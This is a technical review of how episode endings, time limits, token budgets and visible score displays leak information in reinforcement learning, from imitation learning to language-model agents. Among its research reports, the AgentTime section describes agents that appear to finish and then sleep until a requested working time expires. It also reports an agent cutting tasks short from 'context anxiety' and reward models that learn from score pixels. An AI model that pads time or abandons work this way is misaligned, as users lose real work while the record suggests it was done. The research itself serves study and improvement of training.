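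- Adding advantage prediction made no noticeable difference to performance.
- PPG's policy features held more level information than those of separated PPO, yet PPG scored higher. Garcin and colleagues credit its large and varied batches, which favour value information that holds across levels.
- Separating the networks raised the value information in PPO's policy features by 37%, although nothing trained them to predict value. The critic still influences which actions the policy learns, and it appears to steer the agent towards experience that carries more information about value.

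Their measures cover level identity and value but not the number of remaining steps, so it is unclear how much of the memorising concerns time. A two-network version of PPO in *DNA* (2022) also did better than ordinary PPO on Procgen's hard setting, with a normalised score of 0.65 against 0.49, though PPG reached 0.75.

Comparisons with an untuned PPO may also overstate the benefit of a new method, because ordinary tuning could bring some of the same gains. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021) describes a 2020 Procgen competition in which one team vastly outperformed the organisers' baseline by tuning PPO's settings, including the discount factor, and penalising large network weights.

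*On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu, 2023), which shares an author with the original paper, offers a different explanation for poor generalisation. Its agents trained on a five-by-five grid from a fixed start and were then tested from another corner. They stored values in a table, so they had no backgrounds to memorise and no shared features. Agents that explored by occasional random moves learned the training route but did badly from the new corner, while agents that sought out rarely tried actions reliably found the best route from there. The first group's failures came from cells it had seldom visited.

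Jiang and colleagues still accept that, as observed in Ninja, the same scene can have different values on different levels, and that an agent on a new level cannot know which applies. Their method for larger games therefore learns a range of possible values for each action, and the agent explores only where more experience could reduce its uncertainty.

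## Episode endings and score displays as leaks in reward learning

In most of the experiments so far, the designer specified the reward. Many goals are hard to express as a formula, so researchers also train a *reward model*, a network that learns from people what to reward, and then train the agent on its output. But if an episode ends when the agent fails, the episode's length already indicates how well the agent did, and a score on the screen may show the reward directly. An agent can then perform well even if the reward model learned little from people.

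### Learning a reward from demonstrations or comparisons

One source of data for reward learning is demonstrations, which are recordings of an expert doing the task. *Inverse reinforcement learning* looks for a reward function that explains them. Gleave and Toyer (2022) write in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this suits tasks such as driving, which people do easily but can't readily specify. They add that many reward functions fit the same demonstrations, and some of these lead to different behaviour in states the expert never visited. The other source is comparisons, where a person watches two clips of the agent and picks the better one. Comparisons can settle such ambiguities but take more mental effort.

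In *adversarial imitation learning*, a network called the *discriminator* learns to tell the expert's steps from the agent's. It outputs $D$, the estimated probability that a step came from the expert, and the agent's reward increases with $D$. The table shows three formulas for this reward that *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (Orsini, Raichuk et al., 2021) compares.

| Reward | Sign | Expert-like step, $D = 0.9$ | Unlike the expert, $D = 0.1$ |
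|---|---|---|---|
| $-\ln(1-D)$ | always positive | 2.30 | 0.11 |
| $\ln D$ | always negative | −0.11 | −2.30 |
| $\ln D - \ln(1-D)$ | either | 2.20 | −2.20 |

All three formulas give a higher reward to the expert-like step. If all episodes have the same length, maximising any of these rewards brings the agent's behaviour closer to the expert's, though each formula measures closeness slightly differently. If the agent can affect the length, the sign of the reward also matters.

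### A reward that is always positive or always negative

Let $G_n$ be the return of a run that ends after $n$ steps. Taking one more step changes it as follows:

$$G_n = \sum_{k=1}^{n}\gamma^{k-1} r_k, \qquad G_{n+1} - G_n = \gamma^n r_{n+1}$$

Each extra step adds its reward to the agent's return. If the learned reward is always positive, the agent learns to prolong episodes, and if it is always negative, the agent learns to end them early. These incentives exist regardless of what the demonstrations show.

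With a discount factor of 0.99 and a reward of $\ln D$, an agent that imitates the expert well forever, with $D = 0.9$ at each step, has a return of $-0.105/0.01 = -10.5$. An agent that falls over at once, with $D = 0.1$ for that single step, has a higher return of $-2.3$. The reward $-\ln(1-D)$ can instead favour staying alive too long when the expert finishes by reaching a goal. Finishing, with $D = 0.9$, gives a return of 2.3, while waiting beside the goal forever, with $D = 0.1$ at each step, gives 10.5, even though no step of waiting resembles the expert. The discriminator may learn to lower $D$ for the waiting steps, but their reward can never fall below zero.

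The calculation assumes that nothing follows an ending, which is the textbook convention described earlier. A designer who writes a reward by hand can choose its numbers with that zero in mind, whereas a learned reward may have no meaningful zero. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, fit their reward model $\hat r$ to comparisons by assuming that a person prefers clip $\sigma^1$ to clip $\sigma^2$ with probability

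$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{e^{\sum \hat r(\sigma^1)}}{e^{\sum \hat r(\sigma^1)} + e^{\sum \hat r(\sigma^2)}}$$

where each sum runs over the steps of one clip. If the clips have equal length, adding a constant to every reward multiplies all three exponentials by the same factor, which cancels. No number of such comparisons can determine the constant.

Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change how behaviors rank if all episodes have the same length, but it can reverse the ranking if lengths vary. Suppose one robot walks for 1,000 steps at a reward of 0.1 per step, for a total of 100. Another dives and ends its episode after 50 steps at 0.5 per step, for a total of 25. Subtracting 0.2 from every reward changes the totals to −100 for the walker and 15 for the diver.

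### Opposite biases in the same algorithm

*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) includes two small tasks designed to expose this bias, adapted from an example by Kostrikov and colleagues. The agent moves from a first state to a second. From there it can go back, or move to a third state and end the episode, which otherwise lasts ten steps. In EarlyTerm+ every step gives a reward of 1, so the best plan is to keep going for all ten steps, for a total of 10. In EarlyTerm− every step gives a reward of −1, so the best plan is to end the episode after two steps, for a total of −2.

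The tests covered three public implementations of generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), the original adversarial method, with 15 runs each. All used demonstrations from an optimal expert.

| Implementation | EarlyTerm+ | EarlyTerm− |
|---|---|---|
| From the `imitation` library | matched the expert | worse than random |
| From Stable Baselines | matched the expert | worse than random |
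| From Justin Fu's `inverse_rl` code | worse than random | matched the expert |

The expert demonstrated opposite behaviour in the two tasks, yet each implementation had the same bias in both. Freire and colleagues warn that this bias can distort benchmark results by making performance look better than it should when the bias happens to match the goal.

In an implementation of Christiano and colleagues' method, some runs matched the expert and others were no better than random. The reward model kept its random starting values because every step earns the same reward, so clips of equal length always tie.

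### The advantage that absorbing states removed

The effect also appeared in a much larger study, in which Orsini and colleagues trained more than 500,000 agents to find out which design choices matter in adversarial imitation. In five of their ten tasks, episodes varied in length and longer ones were associated with better behaviour. Four of these involved simulated robots that could fall over, and in the fifth a robot hand could drop a pen.

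On these five tasks, the always-positive reward did much better than the others when the software gave endings a value of zero. Orsini and colleagues suggest that this bias, rather than imitation of the expert, drove much of the learning. The advantage disappeared when they modelled the absorbing state explicitly. Poor tuning is unlikely to explain the gap, since they compared the 95th percentile of performance across many randomly chosen settings for each reward.

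With absorbing states, $\ln D - \ln(1-D)$ did best with demonstrations from a trained agent, and $-\ln(1-D)$ did best with demonstrations from people. The choice of reward formula therefore still matters, but this comparison no longer depends on which formula favours long episodes.

### Giving the ending a value

Kostrikov and colleagues' Discriminator-Actor-Critic corrects the leak from episode endings by learning the value of the state after an episode ends, instead of assuming it is zero. Ending early then helps the agent only if the expert's episodes ended in the same way.

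Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2023), in *LS-IQ*, calculate this value directly. In their method, the reward has a fixed target, which with typical settings is 1 for the expert's steps and −1 for the agent's. An absorbing state repeats its reward $r_A$ for ever, so its value is

$$V(s_A) = \frac{r_A}{1-\gamma}$$

At a discount factor of 0.99, this gives a value of 100 after the expert's endings and −100 after the agent's. IQ-Learn, the method they revised, used zero for both. An agent that never resembled the expert could then expect a return of −100 if it carried on, but only −1 if it ended the episode. With the corrected value, ending the episode gives $-1 + 0.99 \times (-100) = -100$, so the agent gains nothing by stopping early.

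In a toy task, a point had to reach a target without entering a surrounding danger zone that ended the episode. The expert never entered the zone. The IQ-Learn agent failed to reach the target consistently, while the agent with the corrected value for the ending succeeded. LS-IQ also matched or beat the other methods on simulated robots, but those results don't isolate the effect of the ending's value because LS-IQ changed several things at once. When Al-Hafez and colleagues removed its parts separately, they found that fixing the learning targets for the expert's steps improved performance significantly.

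The correction should apply only to terminations. If a recording of an expert stopped only because of a time limit, the learner should bootstrap from the last state.

### Removing endings altogether

Even if an agent values the end of an episode correctly, the designer's rule for when episodes end still gives it information about the task. In Hopper, an episode ends when the robot falls, which marks falling as failure before anyone has judged a clip. Christiano and colleagues wanted to know how much an agent could learn from human comparisons alone, so they treated such endings as a hidden source of supervision and removed all variable-length episodes.

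"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" replaced the episode endings in its simulated robot tasks with a penalty for leaving the permitted range, and the agent had to learn this penalty through the reward model. The Atari games still restarted after a loss, but the agents received no signal that a life or a game had ended, so each game became a single continuous episode. However, the paper's list of standard Atari settings still includes ending an episode when a life is lost, which conflicts with this description. In experiments where a program replaced the human raters, the program penalised the end of a game in every game except Pong.

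Human raters could still indicate that dying was bad. Their instructions were to treat a clip that showed a death as "definitely bad" and a clip that began after the death as average play, and to ignore how many lives the agent had left and how far it had progressed. Information about failure thus reached the agent through the raters' choices, as intended.

Fixed episode lengths also solve the problem of the unknown constant. If the diving robot stays on the floor until step 1,000, subtracting 0.2 from every reward lowers its total and the walker's by the same 200 points, so their ranking doesn't change.

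### What fixed length costs

With endings removed, the agent may spend much of its time in useless states. A robot that falls at step 50 of a 1,000-step episode and can't get up spends 95% of the episode on the floor. The fixed limit also has the problems of time limits described earlier.

A more serious problem is that the agent may lose too little by failing. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, kept the continuous episodes and combined comparisons with expert demonstrations. Their Seaquest agents never learned to surface for oxygen, because the extra time spent shooting outweighed the small penalty for the end of the game. Suppose, with invented numbers, that surfacing uses up time in which the agent could earn 5 points, and that the penalty is 3. If a new game starts right after the agent dies, it loses less by dying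 than by surfacing. If the episode really ended, the agent would also lose all later reward. The agents scored about 500 points, compared with 12,400 for the same algorithm trained on the true reward. The missing ending probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because Ibarz and colleagues also found that comparisons failed to convey how much more bringing divers to the surface was worth than shooting enemies.

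Agents can learn to seek restarts. In Pong and Breakout, the human raters cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so dropping the ball was sometimes worthwhile for the agent because the restart gave it an easy hit. Penalising failure heavily can instead make an agent passive. This happened in Montezuma's Revenge, an exploration game, when the human rater punished deaths that the game's score doesn't penalise.

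Whether to keep the endings therefore depends on the purpose of the training. An experiment that measures how much an agent learns from people should remove the endings. If a fall will also end the run in deployment, the ending is a legitimate part of the task, and the algorithm should keep it and give it the right value.

### Reward models that read the score

Christiano and colleagues also replaced the score area with a black background in all seven Atari games, because an agent could in theory work out the reward just by reading the score. They covered the count of enemy ships in BeamRider, which tracks the agent's success at shooting, and the speedometer in Enduro, where the agent earns points at a rate proportional to the car's speed.

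In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained reward models for Breakout and Seaquest to predict the true reward from four stacked frames, with the score visible. They then made saliency maps of the models by blurring parts of the frames. The Breakout model depended most on the ball, and the Seaquest model on the score display.

The difference came from when the score display updates. In Seaquest the displayed score changes on the same step as the reward, so the model can predict the reward by detecting that the pixels have changed, without reading the digits. In Breakout the display updates one step later, too late to help with the prediction, so the model has to track the ball.

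This delay would probably offer less protection if the model learned from comparisons. Christiano and colleagues' Atari clips lasted 25 steps, and the model had to match only each clip's total reward. A model that responded to the Breakout score one step late would still get the total right unless the player scored at the edge of the clip.

When Michaud and colleagues removed the score from the screen without retraining the reward models, the Breakout model's predictions stayed the same, but the Seaquest model's became noisy. They then trained PPO agents for ten million steps on either the true or the learned reward and measured the true return.

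| Game and display | Trained on true reward | Trained on learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout, score visible | 360.3 | 141.9 |
| Breakout, score hidden | 258.5 | 90.1 |
| Seaquest, score visible | 1,746 | 712 |
| Seaquest, score hidden | 934 | 540 |

Hiding the score lowered the return of agents trained on the learned reward by 24% in Seaquest and 37% in Breakout, even though only the Seaquest reward model relied on the display. Agents trained on the true reward also did worse without the score, so some of the loss came from the agents' own use of the display or from chance. The table gives one figure per condition and no spread between runs, so small differences are hard to interpret. It does show that a noisy reward model can still train a useful policy. Michaud and colleagues conclude that their maps can't predict how much worse a policy will perform.

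A simpler example from the same paper shows how a reward model can give correct rewards throughout training for the wrong reason. In a small grid, an agent earned 1 for covering a goal block. The model learned to output about 1 whenever no goal block was visible, which normally happens only when the agent is standing on it. When the block was deleted, the model still gave a reward close to 1. An agent trained on this model would be rewarded for destroying the goal if it could.

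Michaud and colleagues recommend removing the on-screen score when testing reward learning on Atari games. It has to be removed in the same way in all the data. Ibarz and colleagues discovered by accident that when the blacked-out area in the demonstrations was slightly misaligned with the one in the agent's frames, the agent scored zero in the games that relied most on demonstrations.

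## Time, token and turn limits in language-model agents

Developers also train language models with reinforcement learning, and these episodes can also end before the agent has finished. A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token is an action, and the state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far. The episode ends when the model produces a special token that closes its response. If the agent uses tools, such as a search engine or a program that runs code, the episode is the whole exchange of messages and tool results. Trainers limit episodes by tokens, turns or seconds, because long episodes use a lot of compute and some would never end.

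A language model usually receives its only reward at the end, when a program checks the final answer, so a response cut off one token before the answer receives no reward, however good the reasoning was. A walking robot loses less from a cutoff because it keeps the reward from every earlier step.

The text so far shows a language model how many tokens it has written, but normally not the token limit, and it shows elapsed time only if the software adds timestamps. A model can learn a fixed token limit from experience, much as an agent without a clock can count its steps, but it has no comparable way to learn how many seconds have passed.

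### Scoring, masking or penalising a cut-off response

*DAPO* (2025) describes how ByteDance and Tsinghua University trained a model with 32 billion parameters on competition mathematics. The starting point was group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a relative of PPO that has no critic. The model writes 16 responses to each question, and the advantage of response $i$ is its reward compared with the group's:

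$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

A correct answer earns 1 and any other response, including one that hits the token limit, earns −1. Suppose four responses are correct, four are wrong and eight run out of tokens. The table shows the advantages if the trainer scores the cut-off responses as failures, scores them as failures but then sets their advantages to zero, or leaves them out before computing the mean and standard deviation. Researchers call both of the last two methods *masking*.

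| Treatment of cut-off responses | Correct | Wrong | Cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score as failures | 1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Set advantage to zero afterwards | 1.73 | −0.58 | 0 |
| Leave out from the start | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0 |

Scoring truncated responses as failures penalises running out of tokens as much as a wrong answer, so the model learns to write less. In the second row, the eight finished responses have an average advantage of 0.58, so the update still favours finishing. In the third row that average is zero, so the model learns to be accurate when it finishes but is not penalised for running past the limit.

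Training with a token limit can strongly favor shorter responses. In *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), a model with 7 billion parameters was trained with a limit of about 8,000 tokens, and about 40% of its responses initially hit that limit. If $c$ is the share of cut-off responses, which count as wrong, and $a$ is the accuracy of the rest, total accuracy is $(1-c)\,a$. With $c = 0.4$ and an invented $a$ of 50%, total accuracy is 30%. The model could raise it to 50% by finishing every response, without reasoning any better. In the Skywork training, accuracy on finished responses began to improve only after step 100. Masking the cut-off responses slowed the decline in response length.

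In the ByteDance experiments, masking raised the score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 30% to 36%. *DAPO* attributes the gain to less noise in the reward, since scoring cut-off responses as failures can penalise sound reasoning for its length alone. The researchers added each technique on top of the earlier ones, so the gain from masking might have been different if they had added the techniques in another order.

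Masking also exempts responses that deserve a penalty. The same report notes that extremely long responses often contain gibberish or repeated words. In *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026), which trained models to write code, masking more of the cut-off responses made response lengths grow faster and settle closer to the limit. Masking 30% of them affected growth nearly as much as masking all. With full masking, performance rose quickly and then fell, while less masking led to a slower rise and a higher peak. Masking a cut-off response only if it contained no wrong answer and no repetition gave better final results.

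Masking can stop learning altogether if too many responses hit the limit. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of lessons from training runs, describes a run in which many good responses were long and routinely reached the limit, so masking discarded most of the batch. GRPO learns from differences in reward between responses to the same question. If all the rewards are identical, every response has an advantage of zero. If six of eight responses are cut off and the other two are each right half the time, those two earn the same reward half the time, and the model then learns nothing from the group. The reward in this run went flat, and the training loss did not reveal the cause. Raising the limit fixed the problem.

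For agents, the limit may be a number of turns. *Video-o3* (2026), which trains a model to search long videos for clues, multiplies each advantage by

$$M_i = \mathbb{1}\{\text{length}_i \le C_{\text{context}}\}\cdot\mathbb{1}\{\text{turns}_i \le C_{\text{turn}}\}$$

so a run that breaks either limit has no effect on the update. This is the method in the second row of the table. It keeps the agent from learning that a long search is bad in itself, but it also teaches nothing about how to finish a search in time.

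A penalty that grows gradually is another option. The ByteDance researchers set the limit at 20,480 tokens but began to subtract reward at 16,384:

$$R_{\text{length}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{up to } 16{,}384 \text{ tokens} \\[2pt] -\dfrac{\text{length} - 16{,}384}{4{,}096} & \text{from there to } 20{,}480 \end{cases}$$

A correct response of 18,432 tokens earns a reward of 0.5 instead of 1. A correct response that ends exactly at the limit earns 0, which is better than the −1 for a short wrong answer. The reward therefore favors brevity but does not encourage giving up on a hard question. Adding this length penalty raised the AIME score from 38% to 41%.

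### Finishing the response for the model, or finishing it later

A trainer can also complete a cut-off response. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) stops the model's reasoning early and appends a short sentence that ends the thinking, followed by a final answer. The shortened response then has an answer to check, which favours reasoning that reaches an answer sooner. The model did not generate the appended words, so they could distort the update. The paper argues that the distortion is small because the words are few and the algorithm clips large changes in probability. This assumes that the model itself would have given the ending a reasonable probability.

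*Truncated Proximal Policy Optimization* (Fan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) treats the cutoff as a pause. The aim is to speed up training, since much of the hardware sits idle when a whole batch waits for its longest response. Each round of training generates at most about 8,000 tokens per response. Finished responses leave the batch and new questions take their place, while unfinished ones resume in the next round, up to a total of about 24,000 tokens.

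The policy learns from the unfinished responses too, through a form of partial-episode bootstrapping. The method assumes that one more token barely changes the critic's estimate, so it sets the value after the last token equal to the value before it. There is no discounting and no reward yet, so the last token's surprise is

$$\delta = 0 + \hat v(s_{l-1}) - \hat v(s_{l-1}) = 0$$

This affects the advantage in the same way as the rule that Andrychowicz and colleagues used for abandoned episodes. The policy still learns from changes in the critic's estimate at earlier tokens. With $\lambda = 0.95$, a change 100 tokens ahead has a weight of only 0.6%, so the pause affects little more than the last hundred of 8,000 tokens. Trainers can also leave the newest tokens out of the policy's update. The critic learns only from the real rewards of finished responses, not from its own estimates.

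On a base model of the same size as the ByteDance one, the method scored 62% on the 2024 AIME. It matched ordinary PPO with 20,000-token responses in 60% less time. Its final responses were longer than ordinary PPO's, so the 8,000-token pause did not teach the model to be brief. A response that reaches the 24,000-token limit without an answer, however, counts as a failure, because the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

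### Cutting a run short on purpose

In *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM Agents*, Zou, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained agents on puzzles that require asking questions to find a hidden answer. The agents often got stuck and repeated themselves until the run failed, and the failure then counted against the good questions they had asked at the start.

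Suppose the critic's estimate of success rises from 0.2 to 0.6 as an agent asks useful questions, then falls to 0 as the agent makes no further progress. With $\lambda = 1$ and no discounting, the advantage of the first question is $0 - 0.2 = -0.2$, so the agent learns to avoid asking it. Calculating the advantage only up to the point where progress stops gives $0.6 - 0.2 = 0.4$. Zou and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, a long enough useless ending makes the advantage of early actions negative.

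Zou and colleagues' method, T³, stops a training episode when the set of plausible answers has barely shrunk for several turns in a row. The signal differs by puzzle, and one simple version checks for redundant questions. Across five tasks, they report gains of up to 30 points and up to 34% fewer tokens. A fixed turn limit would also remove some unproductive final turns, but it would cut off episodes that were still making progress.

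### A countdown in a negotiation

An agent facing a real deadline needs to know how much time is left. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026) tests how language models use this information without further training. Two copies of a model, one playing a hiring manager and the other a job candidate, negotiated a contract covering issues such as salary, holiday and start date. Each had private values for the options, and some trades benefited both. They had 240, 300 or 360 seconds, and each message used up the time it would take to speak at 150 words per minute.

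In the control condition, the agents were told the total time only at the start. In the time-aware condition, each message also included the number of seconds left. With GPT-5.1-chat-latest, agents reached a deal in 12 of 300 negotiations (4%) in the control condition and 97 of 300 (32%) in the time-aware one. Adjusted for the deadline and the value of the offer, the odds of an agent accepting an offer were 6.4 times higher with the countdown. The offers and the number of words per negotiation differed little between conditions.

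The agents knew the speaking rate and could see the whole conversation, so they could have estimated much of the elapsed time. An average negotiation of 627 words takes 251 seconds to speak. But the elapsed time also included the time the model took to generate its messages, and the agents could not see that time in the transcript.

The agents could negotiate well under other limits. When Sehgal and colleagues replaced the limit in seconds with a limit of five to nine turns, the agents reached a deal in 98% to 100% of negotiations. Turns are easier to count than seconds, but a long message also uses up no more of a turn limit than a short one, so the unit is not the only difference between the two settings.

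In another condition, the agents received a message without numbers at every turn, saying that the deadline was approaching and that they should act with urgency. This produced more deals than the countdown, and the difference was significant across all deadlines combined. The warning appeared even on the first turn, when minutes remained. Pressure to accept an offer was therefore enough for the agents to close a deal without an accurate clock. Such pressure would be a poor guide in a negotiation where waiting brings better offers, because it doesn't depend on the time left.

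Two follow-up conditions tested other explanations for the countdown's benefit. In one, at every turn the agents saw the total time but not the time left. In the other, they had to estimate the elapsed and remaining time before acting. Each figure in the table is the percentage of 300 negotiations that ended in a deal.

| Follow-up | What the agents had | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.1-chat-latest | GPT-5-mini |
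|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder of the total | Total time, stated once | 40.0 | 2.3 | 19.0 |
| | Total time, every turn | 47.3 | 6.7 | 16.3 |
| | Time left, every turn | 68.0 | 23.0 | 28.0 |
| Own estimate | Total time, stated once | 43.3 | 1.7 | 16.3 |
| | Their own estimate of the time left | 55.7 | 35.7 | 14.3 |
| | Time left, every turn | 70.3 | 23.7 | 35.3 |

Repeating the total time helped two models a little, but in every case it helped far less than the countdown did, so the agents had not simply forgotten the deadline. Estimating the time themselves helped GPT-5.1-chat-latest more than the countdown did, helped GPT-4.1 less, and didn't help GPT-5-mini. Without the speaking delay, GPT-5-mini reached a deal in at least 95% of control negotiations, but in only 21% to 60% when it had to estimate the time.

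The countdown's benefit varied widely between models and was significant for only five of the ten model configurations in the main comparison. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never reached a deal in any condition, so it was impossible to tell whether time was its problem. A second negotiation scenario was so hard that the countdown raised the share of deals from 0% to at most 5%. The study did not test people, so it isn't clear how they would do with a deadline stated only once.

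### A timer the model can consult

An agent can also check the time when it needs to. *Timely Machine* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave models a tool that returns the seconds elapsed since the start of the task, and trained Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, to use it. The model first learned from a million reasoning examples, in which a larger model solved problems with the timer, and from recorded text games. It was then trained with reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, text games and small machine-learning projects.

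For the reasoning problems, with a time limit $T_{\max}$ and an answer after $t$ seconds, the reward was

$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if late} \\ 0.1 & \text{if on time but wrong} \\ 0.6 + 0.4\,\sin\!\left(\dfrac{\pi}{2}\cdot\dfrac{t}{T_{\max}}\right) & \text{if on time and correct} \end{cases}$$

The reward for a correct answer is 0.75 after a quarter of the time, 0.88 after half of it and 1 at the limit, but a correct answer one second late gets nothing. The reward follows a sine curve that flattens near the limit, so waiting until the last moment adds little. But a model that already has the right answer can still gain by waiting, up to 0.4 if it found the answer almost at once, so the formula rewards using up the time whether or not the extra reasoning is useful. The trained model didn't always wait, and in one example from the paper it answered a geometry question after 1.36 of its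 5.31 seconds.

During training, the timer ran at a randomly chosen speed with a little noise, so the model couldn't rely on a fixed number of tokens per second and had to read the timer. The reading still matched the deadline, unlike that of an on-screen clock randomised to make it useless.

Ma and colleagues tested the result by giving each model three-quarters of the time it had taken on the same question without a limit. The table gives the percentage of questions Qwen3-8B finished on time after different kinds of training. GPQA contains graduate-level science questions, and MATH contains competition-style problems.

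| Training | AIME | GPQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 30.0 | 36.0 | 48.0 |
| Timed examples | 46.7 | 48.0 | 56.0 |
| Timed examples, then rewards for correct answers only | 33.3 | 46.0 | 48.0 |
| Timed examples, then the time-based reward | 53.3 | 52.0 | 56.0 |

Most of the improvement came from the examples. The time-based reward added 6.6 points on AIME (apparently two questions out of 30), 4 points on GPQA and nothing on MATH. Rewarding only correct answers undid most of the improvement on AIME and all of it on MATH, so a model can lose the ability to keep to time if later training ignores time. The fully trained model was also more accurate than the original under the short limit, scoring 33.3% against 26.7% on AIME and 52% against 42% on MATH.

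The trained model also reasoned for longer when it had more time, while the original Qwen models' reasoning length barely changed. Its scores on text games rose too, from 2.3 to 27.5 on *Zork I* and from 5.2 to 29.5 on *Enchanter*. But all four test games were among the 16 training games, so some of the gain may come from knowing the games. On the machine-learning projects, extra time made little difference because the first few attempts largely determined the result.

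### Working for a requested time

A user may also ask an agent to keep working for an hour. Such a request sets a minimum as well as a maximum, unlike a deadline or a training cutoff. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) tested three agents on 222 tasks from 18 existing benchmarks, including science questions, programming, computer use and research. They told the agents to work on each task for the full length of a stated time, from about a minute to 60 hours. They ran each task at three lengths, each usually four times the one before. The agents could check a clock, and nothing forced them to stop at the requested time.

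OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol ran in OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 ran in Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. The last column of the table shows how much longer an agent worked on the same task when the request was 16 times longer.

| Agent | Runs within 5% of the requested time | Typical factor by which runs missed it | Increase in running time for a 16-fold request |
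|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 1.18 | 12.1 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 1.77 | 5.0 times |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 4% | 2.86 | 1.9 times |

Fable mostly worked for as long as the task seemed to need. It ran over on 79% of the shortest requests and stopped early on 89% of the longest, at a median of 0.3 times the requested length. It kept to the requested length much better on open-ended work, such as optimisation problems, where there is always something left to improve. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko ran Fable in Codex and Astra in Claude Code on 34 of the tasks, most of the gap between the two models remained, so it came mainly from the models rather than the software around them.

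On some hard questions, Fable also did most of its thinking before it first checked the clock, then mistakenly counted the requested time from that reading. Given 75 seconds for a chemistry question, it thought for ten minutes, checked the clock to pace itself, and answered after 15 minutes. A timer that reports the time since the start, like the one in *Timely Machine*, would have shown that Fable was already late.

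An agent that ends on time may not have been working until the end. The researchers read the transcripts of 49 Astra runs on agentic tasks that ended on time. Eleven met the standard for real work, meaning that the result was still changing in the last fifth of the run or a necessary job was running. In 24, the agent was re-checking earlier work, which may or may not have been useful. In the other 14, the agent appeared to finish and then ran a command to sleep until the time was up. Sol did the same in 3 of its 13 on-time runs. All four of Fable's on-time runs met the standard for real work, but four runs are too few for a comparison.

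Sleeping to fill the requested time satisfies the literal instruction, and it would also earn reward in *Timely Machine*. Whether this matters to users depends on the task. A closed-book question is better answered quickly, but a user who asks for an hour of testing wants the agent to test for the full hour. On nearly two-thirds of tasks, the score was the same at the longest requested time as at the shortest, and it improved on only about a quarter. On one computer-use task, though, Fable scored 36% when asked to work for 15 minutes and 100% when asked to work for an hour.

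Agents can also hit a requested time with a limited understanding of time. When asked how long a finished run had taken, they gave nearly correct estimates as long as the transcript contained timestamps and other time cues. Without these cues, Sol's typical error grew from a factor of 1.07 to 5.38, and the other two agents' errors reached a factor of about 2.6. Most forecasts made before a task were too long, and even Astra's were typically off by a factor of 2.9.

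Each agent ran each task only once per requested time, with a single wording of the instruction, so the results for individual tasks are uncertain, but the totals are based on more than 650 runs per agent.

### Stopping before the context is full

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, its *context window*. When the window fills during a long run, the software must either stop the agent or replace earlier text with a summary, which developers call *compaction*. Developers have reported agents that wrap up their work early because the window seems nearly full, but these reports come from building products, not from controlled tests. AgentTime also measured early stops, but those followed a request for more time, and the benchmark did not test for context limits.

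Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, reported in *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) that Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete when it appeared to be near the end of its context window, even with plenty of room left. Cognition called this "context anxiety". The model also consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left. Instructions at the start of the prompt weren't enough to stop the behaviour, so the engineers repeated them at the end. It also helped to switch on a one-million-token window but limit actual use to 200,000 tokens. This raised the apparent limit without changing the real one, and the model stopped rushing, which suggests that it had been reacting to the apparent limit, though Cognition published no counts.

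Anthropic reported the same behaviour in *Harness Design for Long-Running Application Development* (2026). With Sonnet 4.5, compaction alone wasn't enough, so its engineers cleared the context completely and started a fresh agent with a written handover. With the later Opus 4.5, the behaviour had largely gone and they dropped the resets. This account is also informal, and it doesn't identify which change in training made the difference.

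An agent should sometimes wrap up early. Suppose it has used 180,000 of 200,000 tokens, needs 50,000 more to finish, and will stop for good when the window is full. It should save its work and write down what remains, for the same reason that the Hopper leaps just before a real deadline. If it has used only 100,000 tokens, it has room to finish, and stopping would mean it had misjudged its budget. If the software compacts the text automatically, even the agent with 20,000 tokens left should carry on, because it can keep working after the window fills. Anthropic's prompting guide therefore suggests telling the model that compaction is automatic and that it shouldn't stop early to save tokens.

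Cognition's solution could cause an agent to lose work if the software stops the run at the real limit of 200,000 tokens. An agent that acts as though it has 800,000 tokens left has no reason to save its work before then.

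## Testing whether reliance on time is legitimate

Experiments on a trained agent can show how much it relies on a clock, but not whether the clock is a legitimate cue. Legitimacy depends on where the agent will be deployed, so the designer has to decide this before running any tests.

### Two questions about deployment

The designer should first ask whether, in deployment, the reward or the way the environment responds to actions will depend on the time remaining. In a one-hour race, the reward depends on it because distance covered after the hour doesn't count. If a robot patrols until its owner switches it off, neither the reward nor the environment's response depends on the time remaining, however short the training episodes were.

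The designer should then ask whether the right action at a given clock reading will be the same in deployment as in training. In Sonic, an agent can properly use the timer on any level to judge whether a long detour is still worthwhile, but not to decide when to jump, because the pits are in different places on each level.

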